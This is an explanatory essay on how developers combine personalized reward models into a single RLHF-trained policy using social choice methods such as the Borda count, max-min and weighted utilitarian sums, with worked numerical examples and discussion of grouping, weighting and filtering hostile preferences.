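# Combining personalized reward models into one deployed policy with social choice rules

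## From many personal reward models back to one shared model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that people prefer its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In standard RLHF, developers fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. A personalized reward model is instead meant to predict the choices of one user or group.

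With personalized reward models, a developer can avoid choosing between people who disagree, but only if each person gets their own language model. A company that serves everyone with the same model has to combine the many scores into one training signal, and the many ways of doing so give different results. Most of these methods come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups with conflicting preferences can make joint decisions through votes or welfare formulas.

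### Learning a score from comparisons

Developers collect comparisons because people find them easier to give than grades. A rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two responses is more accurate, to use an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ it sets

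$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $r$ is the score, $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizing

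$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over all recorded comparisons, with $y^+$ the response the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected.

These formulas use only differences in score. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the trained language model doesn't change either. Their paper introduced DPO, a popular shortcut that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The zero point of a reward score is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, which is harmless for a single reward model but not when someone wants to know which of two users is worse off.

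### From scores to a policy

The deployed language model is a policy, meaning a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Reward training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

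KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what raters compared, and because a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

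The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Put this back into the objective, and for each prompt it shrinks to $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Nothing in $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on $\pi$, so the best policy is the one that brings the remaining divergence to zero, and that is $\pi^*$ itself. Developers cannot compute $Z(x)$ for real text, since it sums over every possible response, and they approach the optimum by reinforcement learning.

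The exponential makes the policy sensitive to small gaps. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and whose scores differ by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the trained policy favors the better one by about 7 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ by about 22,000 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, draw the consequence for disagreement among raters: a slight error in how the reward model combines their judgments can become a large error in what the policy produces. (Their formulas put the penalty at $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ in the survey corresponds to a small one here.)

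### What the score measures

This mathematics is compatible with more than one reading of the score $r$. On the quality reading, $r$ measures how good a response is, and raters' choices are imperfect measurements of that quality. On the descriptive reading, $r$ measures what somebody prefers, whether or not they are right to prefer it.

The literature supports both. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) introduces the Bradley–Terry model as the assumption that people compare latent "quality" scores, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of each item's underlying strength. *From Approximation to Emergence* is more cautious. It says that the score stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator used, and that the fitting procedure cannot show that a response is good in absolute terms.

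The choice of reading matters in practice because it determines what disagreement among raters means. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes the roles that annotators' judgments can play in training. They can be evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true or harmful, or about what a community believes or prefers. Annotators can also extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers had no time for, or hold some authority to decide because they represent the public. When there is a fact to find, a developer can sensibly hire experts, check whether annotators agree and take the majority answer. If the target is the spread of opinion in a community, low agreement is not a defect, and a majority vote discards the distribution the developer wants to estimate, so Coyne recommends recording the percentages.

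Developers who publish their pipelines rarely say which of these they intend, and some mix them. OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne points out that annotators told only to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless cannot tell whether to judge by company policy, community standards or their own views. The scores from a reward model trained on such labels could reflect any of these.

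Personalized reward models fit the descriptive reading much better. Suppose one user's model scores a blunt answer above a gentle one and another user's model does the reverse. Both models can be correct about what their users prefer, but at least one must be wrong if the scores measure how good the answers are.

The training data don't support even a relative version of the quality reading, in which each model measures what is good *for* its user. That version is coherent, but the data record choices, and people often choose things that aren't good for them. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone picking Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers a preference for Doritos, when the person would rather eat better and gives in to what is at hand. A model fitted to those choices predicts the next bag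 of Doritos very well, but the fit is not evidence that the model measures what is good for the person.

### Building a reward for each person

The oldest approach sorts people into categories, such as demographics or personality types, and trains a separate reward model for each. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) objects that these categories are coarse and that many people's preferences do not follow them. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters users who make similar choices. It recommends clustering when no individual has given enough comparisons to train their own model. Larger clusters provide more data but represent each member less accurately.

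Low-rank reward modeling, the approach in *LoRe*, avoids groups altogether. Its assumption is that people differ in a limited number of ways. The developer trains a handful of shared reward components $R_1, \ldots, R_B$, each of which scores every response, and gives each user $u$ a short list of weights:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1} R_1(x,y) + \cdots + w_{u,B} R_B(x,y).$$

Say there are two components, one favoring detail and one favoring brevity. A long answer scores 2 on detail and −1 on brevity, and a short answer scores −0.5 and 1.5. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the long answer 1.4 and the short one −0.1, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that this user picks the long answer 82 percent of the time. A user with weights 0.3 and 0.7 gives them −0.1 and 0.9 and picks the long answer 27 percent of the time. (The labels are for illustration. Components that come out of training do not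 usually have such tidy meanings.)

Training has two stages. In the first, the developer fits the components and all known users' weights together, using the same likelihood as before but with each comparison labeled by the person who made it. In the second, the developer freezes the components and fits only a new user's weights from a few comparisons, which is a small calculation. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a result by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough. Bose and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. Freedman drops this restriction, so the same quality can count in a response's favor for one user and against it for another. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a probability distribution for the new user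 from a small set of past choices, then derives the weights from that distribution.

Accuracy figures may overstate how well these methods capture real people's preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users' preferences along set dimensions of response quality. The third, PersonalLLM, simulates each user as a combination of existing reward models. Low-rank methods assume nearly the same structure, so a good score on PersonalLLM may be weak evidence that they work for people whose tastes are not a weighted mix of a few shared components.

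### Why a provider may still want one policy

Cost is the first obstacle to turning each user's reward into a separate policy. There are infinitely many possible weight lists, and Bose and colleagues dismiss the idea of training a language model for each one. But they also note that earlier work needed only one language model per reward component and blended those models on demand for any set of weights. If that works well enough, a provider with five components would need to maintain only five models. Cost is therefore a real reason to use one shared policy today, though better engineering may make it less important. Park and colleagues motivate their work on combining rewards more simply, by pointing out that current practice already uses a single model.

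Unknown users are a harder problem to solve with engineering. Someone opening the service for the first time has made no comparisons, so the provider has no data for fitting their weights. It must still answer their first question using a default, and choosing that default requires some idea of whom it should suit.

The hardest reason to get around is that many outputs affect people other than the user who asked. Freedman lists uses in which a model moderates an online community, helps a public find common ground on a contested question, or helps allocate donated organs and food. A moderated post stays up or comes down for everybody, and the decision about who receives a kidney can't be personalized either. Private chats raise a weaker form of the same problem, because people have preferences about what a model tells *others*. They may want nobody to receive instructions for building a bomb,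 or no stranger to obtain their home address. A policy fitted to the person asking doesn't account for these preferences. The Stanford chapter calls them "nosy" and notes that most classical social choice theory assumes they don't exist.

### Pooling was already a voting rule

The old single reward model already combined people's rewards as part of the fitting procedure, so personalization did not introduce this step. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward model, fit to everyone's comparisons without regard to who made them, ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

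The rule is the Borda rule. Fix a prompt, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$, which is also the chance that a randomly drawn labeler does. Let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response is its average rate of winning against a response from $D$:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

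The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response. Under those conditions, if $r^*$ is the score function that best fits the pooled comparisons, then $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $\text{Borda}(y) > \text{Borda}(y')$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in the score of any one response must leave the loss unchanged. Differentiating the loss with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives

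$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the true one. The fitted model must therefore match every response's true average, though it may still mispredict individual match-ups. With the other scores held fixed, the left side increases with $r^*(y)$ because the logistic function is increasing, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score.

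For example, suppose 55 of 100 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. The developer compares every pair equally often, and each person chooses according to their ranking.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
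| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Response A beats both rivals in a majority vote and is most people's first choice, but the pooled reward model ranks B highest. The last column gives the solution to the equations above for this case, with A's score set to zero because only differences between scores matter. Those scores imply that 63 percent of people prefer B to A, but 45 percent actually do. No three scores can reproduce all three match-ups under the Bradley–Terry formula, so the fit misses each of them while preserving the averages. Training then widens B's lead. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy produces B more than 99 percent of the time.

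It is debatable whether B is the wrong answer, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, which the developer of a general-purpose assistant might well want. The usual complaint is that it rewards blandness. C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Everyone prefers B to C, so C should not be the output, yet if the developer had left it out, A would have won 55 to 45. The ranking of A against B therefore depends on which other responses are in the comparison set, and someone could exploit the same weakness by adding near-duplicate responses.

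Small decisions in data handling also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each comparison to its majority answer before fitting, treating minority labels as noise. In the example, this step gives A two wins, B one and C none, so the reward model now ranks A first. The developer has switched from the Borda rule to Copeland's rule, which counts majority victories, perhaps thinking of the step as data cleaning.

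Real training meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. Developers see a thin sample of comparisons, and the Stanford chapter warns that they often oversample certain kinds of response, such as long or controversial ones, which changes the opponents that count toward each response's average. A real reward model also can't score each response freely, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that are linear in fixed features of the text: the fitted model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which the true Borda rule never does. Pooling is still not neutral in such cases, because it follows some other rule that nobody has described or chosen.

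Pooling also discards information that no later step can recover. Two responses each win half the comparisons whether everyone is indifferent between them or half the population strongly wants one and half strongly wants the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no procedure that uses only anonymous choices can always rank responses by their average value to the population. In their example, an advice chatbot for college applicants learns from its mostly well-off users to say less about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for poorer students. A developer can tell an indifferent population from a divided one by knowing who made each comparison and having several from each person, and personalized reward models keep that record.

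Freedman argues on these grounds that developers should combine preferences explicitly, using a rule that outsiders can inspect, dispute and change. This is a sound argument for openness about the rule, but not for any particular rule. A developer who fits one reward to the 55 people and another to the 45 keeps both rankings and can defend serving A, B or a mixture of the two.

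## Who is counted, how people are grouped, and how much each group weighs

Before applying a voting rule in the example of the 55 people and the 45, someone has to decide whom to ask, whether to treat them as two groups or 100 individuals, and whether the larger group should count for more. These decisions are not part of any combining formula, and changing them can change the winning policy even if the formula and everyone's preferences stay the same.

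### Whose preferences go in

A provider could count the preferences of its paid annotators, its current users, everyone its model's answers affect, or the public of a country. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) argue that a claim to represent human preferences is hard to assess without knowing whose preferences it covers. A national average and an estimate for one age group measure different things, even if they come from the same poll.

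The choice of whom to count can decide which policy is deployed. Suppose policy P gives members of a majority a reward of 0.8 and members of a minority 0.2, while policy Q gives everyone 0.6. The provider picks the policy with the higher average reward, weighting each person equally. This treats one person's 0.6 as equal to another's, which is a large assumption. If the provider counts its users, and 90 percent of them belong to the majority, it picks P, which averages 0.74 against Q's 0.60. If it counts everyone the answers affect, and 60 percent of them belong to the majority, P's average drops to 0.56 and it picks Q.

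Some people may also count more than others by accident. A pooled reward model's training loss has one term per comparison, so a rater who made 200 comparisons has twenty times the influence of a rater who made ten. With personalized reward models, the combining step can count each person once, however many comparisons they made. But the person with ten comparisons still has the less accurate model, so the combining rule will use a rougher guess at what they want.

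### Drawing the groups

When a developer combines scores from groups rather than individuals, the choice of groups can change which policy wins. Suppose three people's rewards are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 under policy P, and 0.5 each under policy Q. The developer scores each group by its members' average reward, then uses the max-min rule, which picks the policy whose lowest group score is highest.

| Grouping | Lowest score under P | Lowest score under Q | Choice |
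|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate individuals | 0.3 | 0.5 | Q |
| Person 1 alone, persons 2 and 3 merged | 0.6 | 0.5 | P |
| Persons 1 and 2 merged, person 3 alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | Q |
| All three merged | 0.7 | 0.5 | P |

Person 3 does badly under P in every row. Merging them with a satisfied neighbor hides this, because averaging within a group already trades one person's loss against another's gain. The max-min rule then protects the worst-off *group*, so it is wrong to describe the result as protecting the worst-off person. A simple average over all three people avoids this problem, since P scores 0.7 however they are grouped, as long as each group is weighted by its size. Averaging within groups is easy to overlook. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, extends its framework from individuals to groups by taking a weighted sum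 of the members' preferences.

Deciding how to divide people into groups is harder. Outsiders can understand demographic categories and look up how many people belong to each, but these categories are weaker as predictors. Wu and Bodhwani consider them most defensible for defining and auditing a reference population, and warn against assuming that everyone in a category shares one viewpoint. Finer categories also leave little data on each group. For example, dividing a survey of 1,000 people by five age bands, two genders and six religions leaves about 17 people per cell.

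The alternative is to infer groups from people's choices. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) clustered raters using value profiles, which are short written descriptions of a rater's values inferred from their past ratings. These clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic grouping that had at least as many groups. Where demographics did predict ratings, the clusters largely reproduced the demographic groups without access to demographic data. In one dataset, the most important differences between raters did not correspond to any recorded demographic category.

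Inferred groups look like the better choice for predicting preferences, but there are other reasons to count a group separately. A provider may owe an ethnic or religious minority a separate check because the law protects it or because earlier systems served it badly, whether or not its members have distinctive tastes. Users can also ask how well the model serves a demographic group they belong to, such as elderly people. They can't do this for an inferred cluster, and its membership may change when the developer collects comparisons on different prompts. A sensible compromise is to fit rewards on inferred groups and report the results by demographic group as well.

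Demographic groups also overlap. A young Catholic woman belongs to at least three, and adding up the groups' rewards would count her once for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) avoids this by proving a separate welfare guarantee for each group on a list that someone must supply, and the groups may overlap. A group's guarantee is stronger when its members roughly agree, meaning that a single lottery over responses would leave nearly all of them about as well off as their personal favorites would. Disagreement within other groups doesn't weaken it.

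### What a fixed number of groups assumes

Most clustering methods need the number of groups in advance. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) leaves this number to the deployer as a practical setting. Its motivating case is the powered exoskeleton, which American regulators treat as a medical device that needs software validation and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer can validate three control policies far more easily than 3,000.

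The method starts from good-or-bad labels that users give to short clips of robot movement. It first learns a general representation of movement from everyone's clips, ignoring the labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their labels and refitting each reward model to its assigned users. (MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a language model for the worst-off group, finds its groups by a similar alternation.) The method also fits each reward model to the other users' labels, at 5 percent of the normal weight, so that a model with few assigned users does not overfit their labels. Finally, it trains one policy per reward model.

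The tests used 30 simulated users and four simulated walking or running robots. Each user weighed three features of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labeled 50 or 100 clips. The researchers learned two, three or five representative rewards and measured cluster quality with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. With two clusters the method scored 0.64, barely above the best alternative's 0.62. With five it scored 0.54, against 0.27 for the best alternative. With three or five rewards, users were also more satisfied on average than with either a single shared policy or a separate policy per user, and satisfaction was higher among the least satisfied 30 percent.

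Clustering had an advantage over individual models because data was scarce. When Kim, Lee and colleagues raised the number of labels per user to 500 in a further test on one of the robots, the individual policies overtook the clustered ones on average satisfaction. Five representative rewards therefore summarize people well when the developer knows little about them, but there is less reason to use them once the developer knows more. The evidence is also limited to scripted users whose tastes vary in three known ways, so it can't establish how many rewards would represent the users of a chatbot.

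Fixing the number of clusters at five assumes that each person belongs mainly to one of five types. If tastes vary continuously, the boundaries between types are arbitrary, and people near a boundary get a reward that fits them poorly. The assumption harms small groups most, because the fitting procedure selects the clusters that best explain all the labels together. Splitting a large group with mild internal differences may improve the overall fit more than giving 3 percent of users their own cluster. If so, those users are merged into a larger group before the combining rule runs, and no weight chosen afterwards can represent their preferences separately. A developer can at least rerun the whole procedure with several numbers of clusters and check whether the same policy wins.

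### Weight per person or weight per group

In the earlier 90-to-10 population, giving each person equal weight favored P by 0.74 to 0.60. If the developer instead gives each group equal weight, P's average of 0.8 and 0.2 falls to 0.50, and Q wins with 0.60. Each member of the minority then counts nine times as much as a member of the majority. P and Q tie when the minority's total weight is one third, and Q wins when it is higher.

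Weight per person is the natural default because it treats everyone's preferences as equally important. The argument for weight per group is that a minority of 10 percent could otherwise lose every disagreement. Federal systems that give small states extra seats rest on a similar idea. But the results of equal group weights depend heavily on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits the majority into two groups of 45 percent with the same rewards, P and Q tie at 0.60. With three majority groups, P wins by 0.65 to 0.60. The majority gains weight because it is divided into more groups, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Anyone who adopts equal group weights therefore needs an independent reason for where they draw the group boundaries.

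Group weights can be chosen by testing them against data. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict survey answers in 131 countries. For each question, their system constructs demographic groups, generates several perspectives within each group and combines the predicted answers. They compared weighting groups by population share, weighting them equally, and giving smaller groups more weight. Equal weights did slightly better overall. On the main dataset, the largest improvement over population weights across four language models was from 0.275 to 0.267 on a measure of distance from the real survey answers.

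This does not show that equal weights are fairer or settle how much each group ought to count, because the weights that predict best partly compensate for a model's errors. The true distribution of answers in a population is the average over its groups weighted by size, so if the predictions for every group were correct, no other weights could do better. Wu and colleagues found that their predictions were worse for groups with larger weights, which helps explain why giving those groups less influence improved the combined prediction. They also only approximated the population shares, multiplying separate figures for age, religion and so on as if these were independent.

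### Giving each favorite its proportional share

Weights matter less if the policy doesn't have to pick one winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favorite response and aim to produce each response roughly in proportion to the share of people who favor it. The ideal version of this rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, draws a person at random and serves that person's favorite.

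The method works from anonymous comparisons, which don't reveal how many people have a given favorite. They do set a limit. Everyone whose favorite is A will choose A in every match-up, so the share of such people can't exceed A's worst result against any rival. The algorithm calculates this limit for each response and assigns probabilities in proportion to the limits:

$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z), \qquad \pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z} u(z)}.$$

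In the example where 55 people rank A, B, C and 45 rank B, C, A, response A's worst pairwise result is 55 percent, B's is 45 percent and C's is zero. The policy produces A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent, which match the shares of people who rank each first. The pooled reward model almost always produced B.

The limits can be looser. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every match-up is a 50–50 tie. The algorithm then gives each response a probability of one third, even though B is nobody's favorite. It can't do better with these data, because a population spread evenly over all six possible rankings would produce the same ties, and B would be the favorite of a third of that population. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with $M$ possible responses, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee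 every favorite more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

The new method was tested on the rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Standard RLHF produced recommendations that people preferred to a random film 78 percent of the time, but at least one group's favorite never appeared. The most proportional version of the new method gave every favorite at least 49 percent of its share, and people preferred its recommendations to a random film 60 percent of the time. A setting in the algorithm moves the results between these extremes.

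Results with a small language model were weaker. On invented questions about favorite colors, the worst-served color got about 9 percent of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO. On general instructions, the figure rose from 38 percent under DPO to 50 percent when the groups differed in preferred writing style, but only from 13 to 14 percent when they differed in preferred level of expertise. Kim, Zhang and colleagues call these results initial evidence, partly because another language model had to judge which group each response belonged to.

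Personalized reward models would remove the need for the limits, because a developer who has one for each person can count how many people are predicted to favor each candidate response. Proportionality would still be open to the objection that it considers only first choices. In the population split between A and C, a perfectly proportional policy gives each person their last choice half the time, while always answering B would give everybody their second choice. Variety may justify this for film recommendations, but most people would probably prefer the reliable second choice for medical advice.

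### Weights in the collection of feedback

Weights can also enter earlier, when the developer decides whose preferences to ask about. Human labels cost money, so developers sometimes use a language model to predict the labels they don't collect, and the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) take these differences into account when dividing a fixed budget of human labels. They score how accurately the training data represent each person and estimate how much a human label would improve that score. Their method then chooses the next comparison using roughly the product of three numbers: the expected improvement, a fixed weight for the person, and a factor that is larger for people the data currently represent badly.

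One main setting doubles the fixed weight for a designated group and gives fairly strong priority to badly represented people, so a person with an accuracy score of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone at 0.87. These priorities can conflict. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a randomly chosen 10 percent of their simulated people and switched off the priority for the badly represented, the chosen people received over a third of all labels. Their accuracy rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-represented people both fell. Switching the priority back on reduced both these losses and the chosen group's gain.

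The effect on the trained model was much smaller. When the researchers varied the priorities on two of their datasets, the model's accuracy in predicting the preferences of people in its training data changed by at most 0.13 percentage points on any measure. With human labels on 20 percent of comparisons, the method achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, far more than choosing comparisons at random did. This suggests that choosing informative comparisons to label matters much more than setting the exact weights. It is too early to generalize because the preferences were synthetic and the designated group was drawn at random, so its members had no shared outlook for a model to learn.

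### Hostile and uninformed preferences

So far the calculation has included every preference of each counted person, even a preference for other people to do badly. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10 percent of the people counted. One policy answers the minority's questions about its festivals fully, and another dismisses them. The other 90 percent get the same answers to their own questions either way, but they dislike the minority and slightly prefer that its questions be dismissed. The majority's rewards are 0.5 for the helpful policy and 0.6 for the dismissive one, and the minority's are 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weight per person, the dismissive policy wins with an average reward of 0.55 to 0.54. If the developer removes the hostile preference and scores the majority at 0.5 for both policies, the helpful policy wins by 0.54 to 0.46.

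The economist John Harsanyi, a leading defender of adding up individual utilities, would have removed it. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excluded preferences that stem from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill toward others, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. All of a malicious person's other preferences still count in full. The philosopher Robert Goodin named the general practice in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), where he distinguished filtering the preferences that go into a social decision from restricting the decisions that may come out. In this case, a ban on insulting answers would leave the dismissive policy in place if its answers were merely short, whereas filtering the inputs would remove the reason it won.

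The case against filtering starts from the idea that satisfaction counts the same whatever its source. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1973 that a sadist's pleasure is not bad in itself and that sadism is bad because of the harm it does. On this view, the victims' losses should normally outweigh the pleasure without any filter. The example shows that this can fail when enough people share a mild dislike. A stronger objection is that whoever does the filtering gains power over the result. People who want a model to refuse certain questions may be hostile to those who ask them, or they may fear that the answers are dangerous. Whoever sorts these motives can dismiss an unwelcome view by calling it malicious.

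Reward models make the sorting harder because they record people's choices but not their motives. A crude solution is to count only what each person wants from their own conversations. That removes the hostility in the example, but it also removes the wish that strangers not be given bomb-making instructions, which Harsanyi's filter would have kept.

Harsanyi also wanted to correct uninformed preferences. He distinguished what people actually prefer from what they would prefer if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for a rational choice. For example, a patient may prefer an answer that recommends the wrong dose only because they believe the dose is right, and satisfying that preference defeats their aim of getting well. Goodin added that people can have preferences about their own preferences, so if someone wishes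 they didn't want something, others have a reason to discount that want.

Nobody can observe the preference a rater would have if better informed. A developer who fills it in is predicting what the rater would think after being corrected, and can easily predict that the rater would agree with the developer. This is most worrying when the disagreement is about values, because more facts may not bring people together. When the disagreement is about a fact, the developer can often avoid guessing by showing raters that fact, such as the correct dose, before they compare the answers, and then using whatever they choose.

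Hostile preferences can't be tested this way, and counting them is as much a decision as leaving them out. It seems better to exclude only the wish that others be worse off, and to still count safety fears and moral disagreement. A developer who does this should publish the rule and report which policy would have won without it, so that people whose preferences were removed can see what difference the rule made and object.

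## Sum, minimum and product: the main welfare functions

After deciding whom to count and how heavily, a provider still needs a formula that turns everyone's rewards into one number to maximize. Economists call this a welfare function. The best-known ones take the sum, the minimum or the product of the rewards, and maximizing them can lead to very different policies from the same reward models.

Take two groups of equal size, A and B, and a prompt with two possible responses, a and b.

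| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's reward | 3 | 0 |
| Group B's reward | 0 | 1 |

The policy gives response a with probability $p$ and response b otherwise, so group A's expected reward is $3p$ and group B's is $1-p$. For now, we assume that a point of reward means the same in both groups and that there is no KL penalty.

The sum of the expected rewards is $1+2p$, which is highest at $p=1$, where the policy always gives a and group B gets nothing. The minimum is highest at $p=1/4$, where both groups expect 0.75. The product is $3p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$, where group A expects 1.5 and group B expects 0.5.

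### Compromise by lottery

Each response gives one group zero, so its minimum and product are both zero. The policy can still compromise because it is a lottery over responses. Moving $p$ from 0 to 1 traces the straight line between (0, 1) and (3, 0), and every outcome strictly between those endpoints gives both groups something.

Frequent users benefit from this more reliably than someone who asks once. At $p=1/4$, a member of group B who asks a single question gets either 1 or 0. Over 100 similar questions, their average will usually fall between 0.66 and 0.84. In a one-time decision, such as who receives a kidney, a lottery equalizes people's chances but not their outcomes. A lottery may still be the fairest option when there is only one kidney. It is less attractive in content moderation, where identical posts would stay up or come down at random.

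A lottery is a poor compromise when a good middle response exists, as in the earlier case of two halves with opposite rankings. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with rewards. Each half's favorite is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other half, and a third response is worth $1-\epsilon$ to everyone. A coin flip between the favorites gives each half an expected reward of 0.5, so the third response is better whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.5.

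A mixture of two policies is sometimes worse than either policy alone. For example, two colleagues who separately ask which file format to use for a joint project need the same answer, whichever it is, and a mixture can give them different ones. A reward model that scores one response at a time can't represent this, because the value of one colleague's answer depends on the answer the other receives.

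### The sum and Harsanyi's theorem

Weighted utilitarian welfare is

$$W(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V_i(\pi),$$

where $V_i(\pi)$ is the expected reward of person or group $i$ under policy $\pi$, and $w_i \ge 0$ is their weight. Its main attraction is that it counts how much people care as well as how many of them there are. Pooling discards that information, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 70 percent of users value a response 1 point above some default, and the other 30 percent value it 10 points below. The response is worth 2.3 points less than the default on average. But it wins just over 51 percent of comparisons, so a pooled reward model ranks it higher.

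Aouad and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the data, pooling gives the least influence to people with the strongest preferences. Their replacement recovers the average ranking from anonymous comparisons if tastes vary symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated users, it cut disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12 to 8 percent. It doesn't help in the 70–30 example, where tastes are lopsided and it follows the same narrow majority. Personalized reward models let a developer compute the average directly, as long as the scores are comparable.

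Harsanyi, who wanted malicious preferences left out of the sum, gave the best-known argument for summing in 1955. His theorem starts from lotteries. Suppose each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning that they attach a number to every outcome and prefer the lottery with the higher average. Suppose the social ranking, which here is the provider's ranking of policies, works the same way. Finally, suppose that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is indifferent too. Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant:

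$$U_{\text{social}} = \sum_i w_i u_i + c.$$

If society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, the social value of a lottery can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. When a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries give them. Social utility is also halfway between its two values, because it too is an average over outcomes. A function that always behaves like this is a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive if we also assume that the social ranking improves whenever somebody gains and nobody loses.

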